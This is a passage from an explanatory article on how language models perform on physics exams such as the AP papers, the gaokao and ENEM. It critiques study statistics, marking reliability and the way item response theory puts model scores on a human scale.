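The models' highest and lowest mean scores were both in Physics 2, where DeepSeek averaged about 92% and ChatGPT between 82% and 83%. Gemini scored just below DeepSeek, and Claude scored a point or two above ChatGPT.

Scores changed much more from year to year than from model to model. On the 2021 Physics 1 paper, all four models scored between 97.8% and 100%, so the worst of them lost the equivalent of one point out of 45. In 2017 and 2022 they scored only about 72% to 79%, which means losing roughly ten to thirteen points. A teacher who had tried just one of these papers would have come away with a very different idea of the same chatbots. (Reasons why papers differ come up in the next section.)

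Contamination may have raised some of the scores, but ChatGPT got its best Physics 2 result, 100%, on the 2025 paper. Students sat that paper in May, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4.1 mini, so the model can't have memorised the solutions, though a web search could have found them later.

Paul and colleagues describe the models' averages as comparable to strong human performance, but their three physicists did not mark any students' work. The official averages allow a rough comparison. Students averaged 20.4 of 40 points on the 2025 Physics 1 questions, according to the College Board's *AP Physics 1 Scoring Statistics* (2025), and 19.0 of 44 on the 2022 Physics 2 questions, according to its *AP Physics 2 Scoring Statistics* (2022). For the 2021 Physics 1 paper, on which the models were almost perfect, the question averages in UWorld's *AP Physics 1 Score Guide & Score Calculator* add up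 to 18.3 of 45, or 41%. The students worked by hand under a time limit, and different people marked their answers. The College Board used 685 readers for its physics exams in 2024, according to Utter's *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* (2024). Still, a gap of 30 or 40 percentage points is too large to be explained by differences in marking, and the models clearly did better than the average candidate.

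Which model was best? In Physics 1, Gemini came first in five years, Claude in three and DeepSeek in two. To measure how stable the order was, the researchers used Kendall's W, a number between 0 and 1. It works as follows. Rank the four models from 1 to 4 on each year's paper and add up each model's ranks over the ten years. If the order never changes, the totals are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and W is 1. If every model does equally well overall, all four totals are 25 and W is 0. In between,

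W = S/500,

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the four totals and 25.

For Physics 1, W was 0.18, which indicates little agreement, since ten random rankings of four models give a W of 0.1 on average. If the four models were equally good, W would be 0.18 or more about one time in seven (p = 0.14). ChatGPT never came first, but with ten random rankings there is about a 22% chance that at least one of the four models never comes first.

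The data are not enough to support Paul and colleagues' conclusion that current frontier systems have reached broadly comparable competency in this kind of mechanics. Scores varied so much across the ten papers that a real difference of a few points could easily have gone undetected, so the failure to find one is not evidence that there is none. GPT-4.1 mini was also hardly a frontier system.

The Physics 2 ranking was steadier, with a W of 0.53. If the models were equally good, a W that high would occur about once in 800 attempts. DeepSeek and Gemini usually took the top two places, possibly because both reason before they answer, although the study wasn't designed to test this.

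The researchers then compared the models in six pairs. Running six tests raises the chance of a false positive, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which either multiplies each p-value by six or divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six. The table shows the four largest gaps. The last column gives the published p-values divided by six.

| Physics 2 pair | Gap in mean score, points | Published p | p before correction |
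|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini over Claude | 7.0 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek over Claude | 7.9 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| Gemini over ChatGPT | 8.7 | 0.117 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek over ChatGPT | 9.5 | 0.082 | 0.014 |

The paper is inconsistent about which of these differences are significant. In the text, both Gemini and DeepSeek did significantly better than Claude, but in a note under the published table, which gives the threshold as 0.0083, only Gemini did. The note can't be right, because the two comparisons have the same p-value.

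The published p-values probably already include the correction. With ten papers, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can produce only p-values that are multiples of 1/512, and the published figures match 2/512, 7/512 and 10/512, each multiplied by six. The right threshold is therefore 0.05, and the text is correct. The note seems to apply the correction a second time, which would have left no significant differences.

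ChatGPT trailed by more than Claude did, but its gaps are not statistically significant because its scores varied more from year to year. Based on these ten papers, ChatGPT was probably weaker too.

### How far the markers agreed

Three people read each answer in most of the written work, which is a strength of the study because Yeadon and colleagues found that human markers often disagree even on questions worth one or two marks. Paul and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which was only 0.589 for DeepSeek's Physics 2 answers. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, call values from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate and values above 0.9 excellent.

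It would be natural to read 0.589 as a sign that the physicists disagreed unusually often about DeepSeek. It need not be. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the general form of the coefficient as

variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance).

Here the variance of interest is how much a model's true score varies from one exam paper to the next, and the unwanted variance comes from the markers. If a model does about equally well every year, the numerator is small, and even modest disagreement between markers lowers the coefficient.

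DeepSeek had the steadiest Physics 2 scores, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. ChatGPT's was about 10.6. Suppose the markers' errors had a standard deviation of 3.6 points for both models. Treating these spreads as the true ones, the coefficient for DeepSeek would be

4.3² / (4.3² + 3.6²) = 0.59,

and for ChatGPT it would be

10.6² / (10.6² + 3.6²) = 0.90.

The markers are equally careful in both cases, but one result looks mediocre and the other close to excellent. The 3.6 is made up for the example. Finding the real figure would require the typical difference in points between two markers. That difference would also be the most useful information for judging how far to trust a score of 92%.

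Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied samples for such a study and advise readers to look at the confidence interval instead of the single number. If the coefficient describes a single marker, the interval around 0.589 for ten papers and three markers would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.85, which ranges from poor to good agreement.

### Points for graphs that the models did not draw

Markers can agree closely and still all be too lenient, and the graph questions suggest that these markers were. AP students have to sketch curves, plot data and draw diagrams, but the models mostly described their graphs in words.

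The mark scheme of the College Board's *AP Physics 1* (2021) gives 16 of its 45 points for graphs. Some of these graphs are easy to describe in words. In a question about a cyclist who jumps off a ramp, two points are for graphing the vertical velocity as a straight line with a negative slope that starts at *v* and ends at −*v*. That description arguably contains everything the points require. Another question gives three points for choosing scales that use at least half of the grid, plotting measured data correctly, and drawing a reasonable best-fit curve. A model could list its scales and coordinates, but that is not the same as plotting the data.

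A model that got none of the graph points could have scored at most 29 of 45, or 64%. The models scored between 97.8% and 100%, so the physicists must have accepted descriptions of graphs for nearly all of those points. This is defensible if the aim is to test whether a model can describe the graph correctly, but a candidate who handed in the same text in an exam would not get the same mark.

The models' descriptions of graphs didn't always earn the points. One question on the 2022 paper asked how a graph of an oscillating mass changes when the spring becomes stiffer. The models correctly described the change in frequency but left out required features, such as the unchanged amplitude. They also made mistakes in energy bar charts, which the College Board's *AP Physics 1 2022 Free-Response Questions* (2022) told students to complete by shading. In 2017, the other weak year, the last question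 asked only for two sketches of pulses on a string. Some of the difference between good and bad years may therefore depend on how easily the graphs could be described and how generously the markers read the descriptions.

### Misread figures and missing physics

Paul and colleagues sort the models' mistakes into six groups: diagrams, graphs, directions, links between qualitative and quantitative reasoning, circuits, and the right-hand rule. They argue that these tasks need the abilities that separate "genuine physics reasoning from the pattern-matching and linguistic fluency" at which current models excel. If so, a mark of 85% would mostly measure fluency in algebra.

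But a model can get a question with a figure wrong either by misreading the figure and then reasoning correctly about the wrong situation, or by reading the figure correctly and getting the physics wrong. Only the second kind of mistake is evidence that the model is weak in physics. The study's examples include both kinds, and several that could be either.

The clearest case of misreading involves a pressure–volume graph in the College Board's *AP Physics 2* (2021). A gas expands at a constant pressure of 100 kPa from 1 × 10⁻³ to 4 × 10⁻³ m³ (state 2), then cools at constant volume to its original temperature (state 3). The gas does 300 J of work, which is its pressure times its change in volume. For a fixed amount of an ideal gas, temperature is proportional to pressure times volume, so the kelvin temperature in state 2 is four times that in state 3. In the final part, students must say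 which way energy flows when a sample in state 2 touches one in state 3.

None of the four models read the coordinates correctly. They got the temperatures wrong and then predicted the wrong direction of heat flow. Paul and colleagues give this as an example of an early misreading that spoils the later reasoning. The mark scheme, however, has one point for saying that state 2 is hotter and another for saying that energy flows from whichever state the candidate called hotter to the cooler one. A model that misread which state was hotter but knew that heat flows from hot to cold would predict the wrong direction, losing the first point but earning the second.

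The models also misread circuit diagrams. They often mistook series connections for parallel ones and so ranked currents and voltages wrongly, even where their explanations contained correct statements, such as that adding a parallel branch lowers the total resistance. A single misreading can cause several wrong answers, as in the 2017 Physics 1 paper, which has one circuit with a single bulb, one with two bulbs in series and one with two bulbs in parallel. All the bulbs and batteries are identical. Each bulb in series gets half the battery's voltage, while each bulb in parallel gets all of it, so the parallel pair draws four times as much power as the series pair and drains its battery first. A candidate who mixes up the two-bulb circuits will get the ranking of the bulbs and both questions about the batteries wrong, even if they have no false beliefs about electricity.

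Paul and colleagues list the mistake about the two slides under diagrams, but the question says in words that the slides have different shapes and that the blocks start at the same time. Without the figure, a model couldn't tell which slide was steeper at the start, though it could still have worked out that the time spent on the slide matters. A model that considers only the fall leaves out the motion on the slide, which is a failure of physical reasoning, or at least of attention. Students B and C made the same mistake, presumably with the drawing in front of them.

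Bernoulli's equation offers another example that is hard to blame on eyesight. It relates the pressure *p*, height *h* and speed *v* of a fluid of density ρ along a pipe:

p + ρgh + ½ρv² = constant.

Several models left out the height term when they estimated the pressure in a lower section of the pipe. For water, a drop of one metre adds nearly 10 kPa, about a tenth of atmospheric pressure. The simpler explanation is that the models used an incomplete formula, though they may instead have treated the pipe as level.

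Other mistakes are ambiguous. The College Board's *AP Physics 1* (2018) has a question about a dot, P, painted on a string at the bottom of a travelling wave's trough. The dot is momentarily at rest, but its acceleration is upwards because the string pulls it back towards the middle. All four models got the direction wrong. If they answered "down", they may have mistaken the trough for a crest and applied the right rule. If they answered "zero", they probably confused acceleration with velocity, as one of the College Board's sample students may have done. The physicists could have told these mistakes apart from the models' answers, but the published description combines them.

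The same problem affects the question about two charged spheres in the College Board's *AP Physics 2 2016 Scoring Guidelines* (2016). A map shows lines of equal electric potential, 10 V apart. Potential is positive near a positive charge and negative near a negative one, so a 0 V line must lie between two opposite charges. The map has no such line between the spheres, so their charges have the same sign. All four models got the signs wrong. They may not have learned the rule about the 0 V line, or they may have mixed up the lines, which is easy to do on a contour map.

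With magnetic forces, two different mistakes can lead to the same wrong answer. Suppose an electron moves to the right through a magnetic field that points into the page. The right-hand rule gives an upward force for a positive charge, so the force on the electron is downward. A model that leaves out the electron's negative charge will answer "up", and so will one that includes the charge but misreads the field symbol as pointing out of the page. A model that makes both mistakes will get the right answer. Paul and colleagues found models ignoring the sign of the charge, misreading the field and switching the axes, but they classed all three errors under the right-hand rule.

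DeepSeek R1 is a special case because it takes only text as input. Its information about figures came from words and labels, so its mistakes with diagrams are weak evidence of how it reasons about space. It still averaged about 92% in Physics 2, which suggests that the text of many AP questions contains most of what a candidate needs.

Paul and colleagues add that the mistakes come disproportionately from the years with low scores, and take this as a sign that specific failures of reasoning cause the scores to vary. But years with low scores will contain more mistakes whatever the cause. The paper also gives examples of the six groups of mistakes but not the number of points lost to each, so we can't tell how much higher the scores would be if the models interpreted images perfectly.

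A fair test would keep the physics the same and change only how the model receives the figure, as Xiang and colleagues did with other problems. The three physicists' point-by-point marks on the AP papers would already give a partial answer. On the pressure–volume question, one would only need to count how often a model lost the point for the temperatures but kept the point for the direction of the heat.

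## Why a percentage changes meaning from year to year

The four chatbots in the AP study scored at least 97.8% on the Physics 1 questions from 2021 and at most 79.3% on those from 2022. Paul and colleagues ran all their tests between October and December 2025, so the chatbots had little time to get better or worse. The drop must come mostly from the questions, the marking or luck. Exam boards have a harder time explaining a change in scores each summer, because the candidates change as well as the questions.

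### How exam boards allow for a hard paper

The oldest remedy is to set the grade boundaries after the exam. Suppose an A needed 70% of the points last year. If the examiners conclude from the statistics and candidates' scripts that this year's paper was harder, they may lower the boundary to 64%. A candidate with 66% would then get a B one year and an A the next. Some boards instead publish a table that converts each raw score to a scaled score. For example, 31 points out of 40 on one paper and 28 on a harder one might both become 600.

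The board has to know why the average changed before it can set a boundary or fill in a table. A fall of five points could come from a harder paper or weaker candidates. Equating separates the two effects and puts scores from different papers on one scale, usually by using shared questions. Suppose two papers share ten questions and both years' candidates average 60% on them, so the two groups look equally able. If last year's group averaged 62% on the rest of its paper and this year's group averages 55%, the new questions are about seven points harder.

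Shared questions work only while they stay secret. A board that publishes its whole paper after each exam can instead pretest new questions by trying them out on other students beforehand. But students have less reason to make an effort when nothing depends on the result, so the questions may look harder than they are.

The adjustments can be large. In 2021, because of the pandemic, the College Board offered AP Physics 1 on paper and on computers, in many versions. According to the College Board's *AP Physics 1 Exam* (2021), a grade of 3 required one to three more points out of 80 on the easier digital versions than on the main paper exam, and one to five fewer on the harder ones. The cutoff for a 3 could therefore differ by eight points, or 10% of the total, between the easiest and hardest versions.

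A language model's raw score does not account for changes in grade boundaries from year to year. An evaluator who gives a model a complete official exam paper can at least look up that year's boundaries. If the evaluator drops the questions that require a drawing, those boundaries no longer apply, because they were set for the whole paper.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory gives boards a way to calculate these adjustments. Its simplest formula is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A candidate has an ability θ, a question has a difficulty *b*, and the probability of a right answer is

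P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

If a candidate's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a right answer is one half. For a candidate of ability 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, on questions of difficulty 0, and 50% on questions of difficulty 1. On a 40-question paper, the same candidate would therefore get about 29 right answers if the questions had difficulty 0, but only 20 if they had difficulty 1. A candidate of ability 0 would also get 50% on the easier paper, so a score of 50% could come from either candidate.

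Solving the formula for the difference between ability and difficulty gives

θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P)),

which shows that a percentage fixes only this difference. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so someone has to choose where zero lies, and shared or pretested questions have to carry that choice over to later papers.

The Rasch formula assumes that questions differ only in difficulty and that nobody guesses. The three-parameter formula drops both assumptions:

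P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(a(b − θ))).

Here *g* is the chance that a very weak candidate gets the question right, often near 1/*k* for a question with *k* options. The discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability around the question's difficulty. A question with a large *a* separates candidates just below that level from those just above it, while strong candidates do only slightly better than weak ones when *a* is small.

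### Brazil's ENEM from 2009 to 2014

Brazil uses the three-parameter formula for the Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio (ENEM), which students take at the end of high school and which decides entry to most public universities. The natural-science paper has 45 five-option questions, 15 or 16 of them on physics. Inep, the federal agency that runs the exam, fixed the scale in 2009 so that students finishing school that year had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

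*Brazilian National High School Examination* (Barroso, Massunaga and Rubini, 2017) analysed six years of answers from final-year students, between 0.86 and 1.37 million each year. The averages below are for the whole natural-science exam paper.

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, % | 34 | 32 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
| Mean scaled score | 501.1 | 485.0 | 466.5 | 473.0 | 473.3 | 487.6 |
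| Standard deviation | 98.5 | 81.2 | 85.1 | 79.9 | 75.6 | 74.5 |

The percentage of right answers depends on both the difficulty of the exam and the ability of the students, so it can mislead on its own. From 2010 to 2014 it fell by four percentage points, while the scaled mean rose slightly. If the scaling is sound, the 2014 exam was harder and the students were about as able as before. From 2010 to 2011 the percentage stayed at 32% while the scaled mean fell by 18.5 points, which implies that the 2011 students were weaker and their exam was easier.

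The scaled means also need some caution, because the 2014 paper was most precise for students about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and measured those below the mean poorly. That suits a university entrance exam but makes the national average unreliable. Blind guessing on five options earns 20%, so an average of 28% is only 10% after chance correction.

The scoring method may also explain some of the shrinking standard deviation. Inep averages all the ability levels that could have produced a student's answers, giving more weight to levels that are common among students. If the answers contain little information about the student's ability, this average stays close to the middle. Scores on a very hard exam can therefore bunch together even if students' abilities vary as much as before.

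In physics, students did worse than random guessing on problems that needed several steps, and well below average on those with calculations. Many also missed two questions that look easier. A 2012 question asked which tyres would stop a tractor from compacting the soil. The correct answer, chosen by 44% of students, was wider tyres, because they spread the weight and reduce the pressure. Another 33% chose narrower tyres, also believing that these reduce the pressure. A 2011 question asked which ways of connecting a battery, wires and a bulb would make the bulb light up. Only 35% got this right, and about 40% chose answers in which a wire touches the glass.

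Inep did not publish the values of *a*, *b* and *g*, so Barroso and colleagues estimated them from the students' answers. For 2009, scores based on their estimates matched the official ones almost perfectly. The last three rows of the table come from putting these estimates into the formula.

| | Tyres | Bulb |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty *b* | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Discrimination *a* | 2.1 | 0.41 |
| Guessing *g* | 0.23 | 0.05 |
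| Average student's chance of a right answer | 35% | 34% |
| Chance one standard deviation above average | 69% | 43% |
| Chance two standard deviations above average | 94% | 53% |

Suppose both questions were on one short paper. Ana gets the tyre question right and the bulb question wrong, while Bruno does the opposite, so each scores one out of two. With Inep's averaging method, Ana's estimated ability is about 0.31 and Bruno's is about −0.18. On a scale with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, these become 531 and 482.

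Bruno scores lower even though he solved the question with the higher difficulty. From one standard deviation below average ability to one above, the chance of a right answer rises from 26% to 43% on the bulb question, but from 25% to 69% on the tyre question. His success with the bulb is therefore weaker evidence of his ability than his mistake with the tyres. Under the Rasch formula, which has neither *a* nor *g*, both students would have received the same score.

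The guessing term also matters, and accounts for nearly all of the weaker student's 25% chance on the tyre question. When a candidate misses many easy questions but gets a few hard ones right, the formula counts those right answers as probable guesses and gives little credit for them. These effects partly cancel out over the full 45 questions, but in 2013 the number of right answers still accounted for only about 76% of the variation in scaled scores.

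To put a language model on this scale, an evaluator would need the question parameters and the model's answer to each question, not just its percentage. The conversion would also rest on two assumptions that are doubtful even for students. The first is that all 45 answers depend on a single ability, although the paper mixes physics, chemistry and biology. The second is that the chance of a right answer rises steadily with ability, which was not true of two questions in the 2010 paper.

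The second assumption is that a question's difficulty depends only on the question. The ENEM has 90 multiple-choice questions a day with no scheduled breaks, and different booklets put the same questions in a different order. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (Reyes, 2023) compares students' answers to the same question at different points in the day. Students answered correctly 34.3% of the time on average, but were 7.1 percentage points less likely to get a question right at the end of the day than at the start. In Rasch's terms, tiredness made the question about 0.3 units harder. A language model that receives each question in a new session doesn't get tired, so part of the difficulty that examiners measured doesn't apply to it.

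### When the exam itself changes

Equating assumes that the old and new papers test roughly the same thing. When a ministry or exam board changes the content or format, scores from before and after the change may not be comparable, even after they are adjusted for difficulty.

In 2025, Vietnam replaced its physics exam of 40 four-option questions with a three-part paper. The exam still lasts 50 minutes and is worth 10 points. The first part has 18 four-option questions worth 0.25 points each. The second has four groups of four statements, and the candidate marks each statement true or false. A group earns 0.1 points for one correct answer, 0.25 for two, 0.5 for three and 1 for all four. The third part has six short-answer questions, also worth 0.25 points each, in which the candidate enters a number.

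This rule heavily penalises a single mistake. A candidate who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time earns, on average, 81% of the points for a group. At 75% accuracy the average is 58%, and with blind guessing it is 31%.

The new format could have lowered ChatGPT's 2023 average by a few tenths of a point. ChatGPT averaged 6.1 out of 10 on the old papers. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't answer, that average means it could answer about 48% of the questions. If it could answer the same share of each part of the new paper, it would average 61% on the four-option questions, 57% on the true/false groups and 48% on the short answers, for a total of 5.75. This difference is much smaller than the gap between ChatGPT's 6.1 and the averages above 9.6 that Nguyen and colleagues found for newer models. But it could still distort a comparison between two models of similar strength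 if they were tested on papers from different periods.

The College Board revised AP Physics 1 for the 2024–25 school year. The old exam had 50 multiple-choice questions, including five with two correct answers each, according to UWorld. The new one has 40, all with a single correct answer. The free-response section went from five questions worth 45 points to four worth 40. Fluids moved into the course from Physics 2 and now make up 10–15% of the exam. The College Board revised its calculus-based mechanics exam at the same time, and that exam's *Free-Response Questions (FRQs) and Scoring Information* page warns that the older questions "do not completely align with the current" exam.

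Students' grades rose sharply with the revision of the AP Physics 1 exam. *2024 AP® Physics 1* (Utter, 2024) reports that 47.3% of students got a 3 or higher in 2024. A year later the share was 67.3%, according to the College Board's *AP® Physics 1 Student Score Distributions* (2025), and the mean grade had risen from 2.59 to 3.12. Changes in the exam and in the standard for each grade are a more likely explanation than such a large gain in students' knowledge of physics, so a model's grade from before the revision shouldn't be compared with students' grades from after it.

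### GPT-4's grade of 4

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 on AP Physics 2, which placed it between the 66th and 84th percentiles of test-takers. GPT-3.5 scored 3, between the 30th and 66th. OpenAI took the questions from official past papers and commercial practice books, and converted marks to grades with publicly available methods. The result is now of historical interest as an early, widely read attempt to express a model's physics score on a human scale.

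The percentile is a range because AP grades are coarse. About 66% of students got a 3 or lower and about 84% got a 4 or lower, so someone with a 4 is somewhere in between. The top of GPT-3.5's range is the bottom of GPT-4's because the two models got adjacent grades. Their underlying exam scores could differ by one point or by many.

A percentile also depends on who else took the exam. The grade distributions make it possible to work out what a 4 would have meant elsewhere:

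| Exam | Percentile range of a grade of 4 |
|---|---|
| Physics 2, 2024 | 63rd to 81st |
| Physics 1, 2024 | 72nd to 90th |
| Physics 1, 2025 | 56th to 80th |

In 2024, 22,804 students took Physics 2, as Utter reported, while 164,481 took Physics 1. Students who choose a second physics course are probably better at physics than average, so beating two-thirds of them is more impressive than beating two-thirds of all eighteen-year-olds. In Physics 1, the bottom of the percentile range for a score of 4 fell by 16 points in the year the exam changed.

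The percentile therefore assumes that the model's questions were as hard as the official paper's, that its markers were as strict as the official readers, and that the grade boundaries fit this mix of questions. Even then, it gives only the model's place among the students who sat that exam. Students with the same grade probably have broadly similar strengths. GPT-4 may have earned its points on quite different questions, in which case the grade hides larger differences between GPT-4 and a student than between two students.

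### Were the models' bad years hard for students?

If the 2017 and 2022 Physics 1 papers were simply harder than the one from 2021, students should have struggled with them too. Grades are no help here. The share of students with a 3 or higher was 41.9% in 2017, 42.1% in 2021 and 43.3% in 2022, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *AP Physics 1*, but the boundaries exist precisely to keep a hard paper from lowering the grades. The comparison needs raw points, which the College Board publishes as a mean for each free-response question. Adding these up gives:

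| Free-response questions | Points available | Students' mean | Students' mean, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics 1, 2019 | 45 | 18.2 | 40 |
| Physics 1, 2021 | 45 | 18.3 | 41 |
| Physics 1, 2025 | 40 | 20.4 | 51 |
| Physics 2, 2018 | 44 | 20.4 | 46 |
| Physics 2, 2022 | 44 | 19.0 | 43 |
| Physics 2, 2025 | 40 | 26.1 | 65 |

The models did best on the 2021 Physics 1 paper, which was no easier for students than the 2019 one. In 2025 students did about ten points better than in 2021, while ChatGPT had its worst Physics 1 result, 73%, down from 97.8%. In Physics 2, however, the student average and ChatGPT's score were both highest in 2025. Six papers are too few to establish a general pattern, and the revision makes it hard to compare 2025 with earlier years.

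Difficulty alone can't explain why ChatGPT's score in Physics 1 fell while the students' average rose. In the Rasch formula, a harder paper lowers everyone's score and an easier one raises it. For difficulty to account for ChatGPT's fall, the 2025 questions would have to be about 2.8 units harder than those of 2021. Students averaged 51% on the 2025 questions, so the same students would have averaged about 94% on the 2021 paper, but the actual average in 2021 was 41%. The formula only roughly fits questions with partial credit, but that isn't enough to explain so large a gap. DeepSeek also scored 97.7% on the 2025 questions, which would be odd if the paper had become so much harder for everyone.

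Some of the drop in ChatGPT's score may be bad luck. The 2025 exam has only four free-response questions, and the largest is worth 30% of the points, so a model can lose many points through one early mistake in a long question. Paul and colleagues conclude that an exam's difficulty depends on the model.

They suggest that the 2021 paper suited the chatbots because it may have involved more straightforward use of formulas. Its first question supports this. A cyclist rolls down a ramp from height H₀ and leaves it at an angle θ to the horizontal, and students have to find the horizontal distance X₀ that the bicycle covers before it returns to its launch height. In the College Board's *AP® Physics 1 2021 Scoring Guidelines* (2021), the solution starts with conservation of energy, which gives a launch speed of v = √(2gH₀). The time in the air is 2v sin θ/g, and the horizontal speed is v cos θ.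 Multiplying the two and substituting for v gives

X₀ = 4H₀ sin θ cos θ.

This was by far the hardest question on the exam for students, and only about 3% earned all seven points, according to the College Board. Students were also weakest at using mathematical routines in the multiple-choice section. None of the four chatbots lost more than the equivalent of one point on the whole free-response section, so each must have earned at least six of the seven points on this question.

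## Do models find the same questions hard as students do?

Students who can solve the hardest question on an exam, such as the cyclist question on the 2021 AP paper, can usually solve the easier ones too. This is partly why an exam mark predicts a student's other results. A language model may not follow this pattern, and may get questions wrong that students find easy while solving ones they find hard.

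A student and a model can get the same mark on one exam but have different expected marks on the next. Suppose an exam has ten easy questions with a Rasch difficulty of −1 and ten hard ones with a difficulty of 1. A student of ability 0 would get about 73% of the easy questions and 27% of the hard ones right, for a total of ten out of 20. A model that gets half of each kind right also scores ten. On a new exam with only easy questions, the student would score about 73% and the model 50%. With only hard questions, the student would score about 27% and the model 50%.

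### Scores that hardly followed difficulty

An early attempt to check which questions models get wrong used the gaokao, China's national college entrance exam. In *GAOKAO-Eval*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected two sets of exam papers right after students sat them in June 2024. They tested open models released before the exam, so the questions could not have been in the training data, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out in May. Fifty-four experienced gaokao examiners marked the written answers without knowing that they came from AI. The mark for each question was the average from at least three examiners.

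The researchers then compared the models' score on each question with that question's difficulty. The correlations were low, and scores varied widely among questions of similar difficulty. Fitting the Rasch formula to the scores gave an R² of about −0.2.

R² measures how much better a curve predicts the scores than their plain average does:

R² = 1 − (sum of the curve's squared errors) / (sum of the average's squared errors).

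R² is 1 for a curve that fits perfectly and 0 for one that predicts no better than the average. Suppose a model scores 50%, 70%, 40% and 60% on four questions, from easiest to hardest. The average is 55%, and predicting that for every question gives squared errors that add up to 25 + 225 + 225 + 25 = 500. A curve that predicts 65%, 60%, 50% and 45% is off by 15, 10, 10 and 15 points, so its squared errors add up to 650. R² is then 1 − 650/500 = −0.3, which is negative because the curve predicts the scores less accurately than guessing 55% every time, regardless of difficulty.

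A Rasch curve can fit the data worse than a flat line because the formula has no adjustable slope, so changing the candidate's ability only shifts the curve sideways. A negative R² therefore suggests that the models' scores fell more slowly with difficulty than the formula predicts, if they fell at all.

However, the slope also depends on the units of difficulty. If the ratings put two questions two units apart when their difficulty for students differs by only one, the theoretical human curve will be too steep to fit students' results as well. Lei and colleagues compared the models with this theoretical curve, not with real students' answers, so they couldn't check this.

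Even a candidate who fits the Rasch model perfectly would not get an R² near 1 on questions marked right or wrong. If their chances of success are spread evenly from 20% to 80%, those chances have a variance of 0.03, while the right and wrong answers have a variance of 0.25, so the best possible R² is 0.03/0.25, or 0.12. Partial credit would raise this limit, but an R² of −0.2 is still closer to human behaviour than it looks.

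### Difficult for whom?

The weakest part of the study is its measure of difficulty. The ratings combined expert annotation with an Elo system, a method from chess that ranks items using many pairwise comparisons. Language models made some of the comparisons between questions. The final ratings agreed closely with the experts' (a correlation of up to 0.94), but they did not use the share of students who got each question right.

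Experts' difficulty ratings are somewhat informative. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), American students did better on maths problems that experts had labelled easy than on those labelled hard. Models' ratings may be less so. When the study asked models to predict the percentage of students who would solve each problem, the correlations between the predicted and true percentages were between −0.14 and 0.14.

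Errors in the difficulty ratings make the link between difficulty and scores look weaker than it is. Suppose the difficulty of questions for students has a correlation of −0.6 with a model's scores and 0.5 with the ratings. If the errors in the ratings are unrelated to the scores, the correlation between ratings and scores will be only −0.3, and the model will seem to share less of the students' pattern of difficulty than it does.

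*KMMLU* (2024), a benchmark of Korean-language questions, offers some support for the main finding, using people's actual results. It found that the models of the time did about equally well whether people's accuracy was high or low. The models' results correlated strongly with one another, so their errors were not random, but their shared order of difficulty differed from people's.

Better data now exist for mathematics. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) gives official error rates for 339 questions from Korea's college entrance exam, which about half a million candidates take each year. In an earlier collection from the same exam, *Evaluating Multimodal Generative AI with Korean Educational Standards* (2025), the error rates range from 10.6% to 98.2%. With similar data for a physics exam, an evaluator could compare models and students on each question without relying on estimates of its difficulty.

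### Physics in the 2024 gaokao

*GAOKAO-Eval* examines whether high scores reflect strong abilities, but the physics scores were low. On the New Curriculum exam paper, the best score was 42 out of 110, from Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. On the other exam paper, National Paper A, the best was 38, from Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. GPT-4o scored 36 and 31, respectively.

The marks for each type of question on the New Curriculum paper are more informative than the totals. In the table below, WQX is a model the researchers trained on 17.5 million exam questions. The last column averages all eight entries, including two versions of Qwen2-72B.

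| Question type | Points available | GPT-4o | WQX | Average of eight entries, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, one right option | 30 | 18 | 18 | 48 |
| Several right options possible | 18 | 6 | 12 | 25 |
| Fill in the blank | 18 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Free response | 44 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 110 | 36 | 39 | 24 |

GPT-4o and WQX differ by only three points in total, but GPT-4o earned more than a quarter of its points on the free-response questions, where WQX earned none.

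On this paper, the models did much worse on free-response questions than on multiple choice. Guessing explains only part of the gap, because the multiple-choice average is still 30% after correcting for chance with four options. Since the long written questions are usually the hardest, physics scores may have followed difficulty more closely than the overall result suggests. The gap was smaller on National Paper A, where the models averaged 32% on multiple-choice questions and 22% on the main free-response questions. In both comparisons, the questions also differ in format, so the effect of difficulty can't be isolated.

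Questions with images complicate the results further. Five of the eight entries combined a text model with a separate multimodal model for these questions. Qwen2-72B got its 42 points from the text alone, but the score fell to 19 when a much smaller multimodal model answered the questions with images. The Rasch formula assigns each candidate a single ability, but these combined entries had two, so their score on a question could depend more on whether it had an image than on how hard it was.

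Lei and colleagues also argue that markers disagree more about models' answers than about students' answers. They measured the share of marks more than one standard deviation from the average for the same subject and model. In physics this was often below 20%, compared with up to 41% in politics. But this share does not show how large the disagreements were. If marks follow a normal distribution, about 32% lie more than one standard deviation from the average, whether that standard deviation is half a point or ten points. The paper gives no such figure for students' scripts, so the claim that markers disagree more about models' answers remains untested.

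In a last experiment, the researchers replaced the difficulty ratings with the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used to reason about each question. R² rose from −0.22 to 0.10, so the token counts predicted the scores better than the ratings did, though the fit was still loose. Scores tended to be lower on questions where o1 used more tokens, but this doesn't mean that o1 found the same questions hard as students do.

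### Do models choose the same wrong answers?

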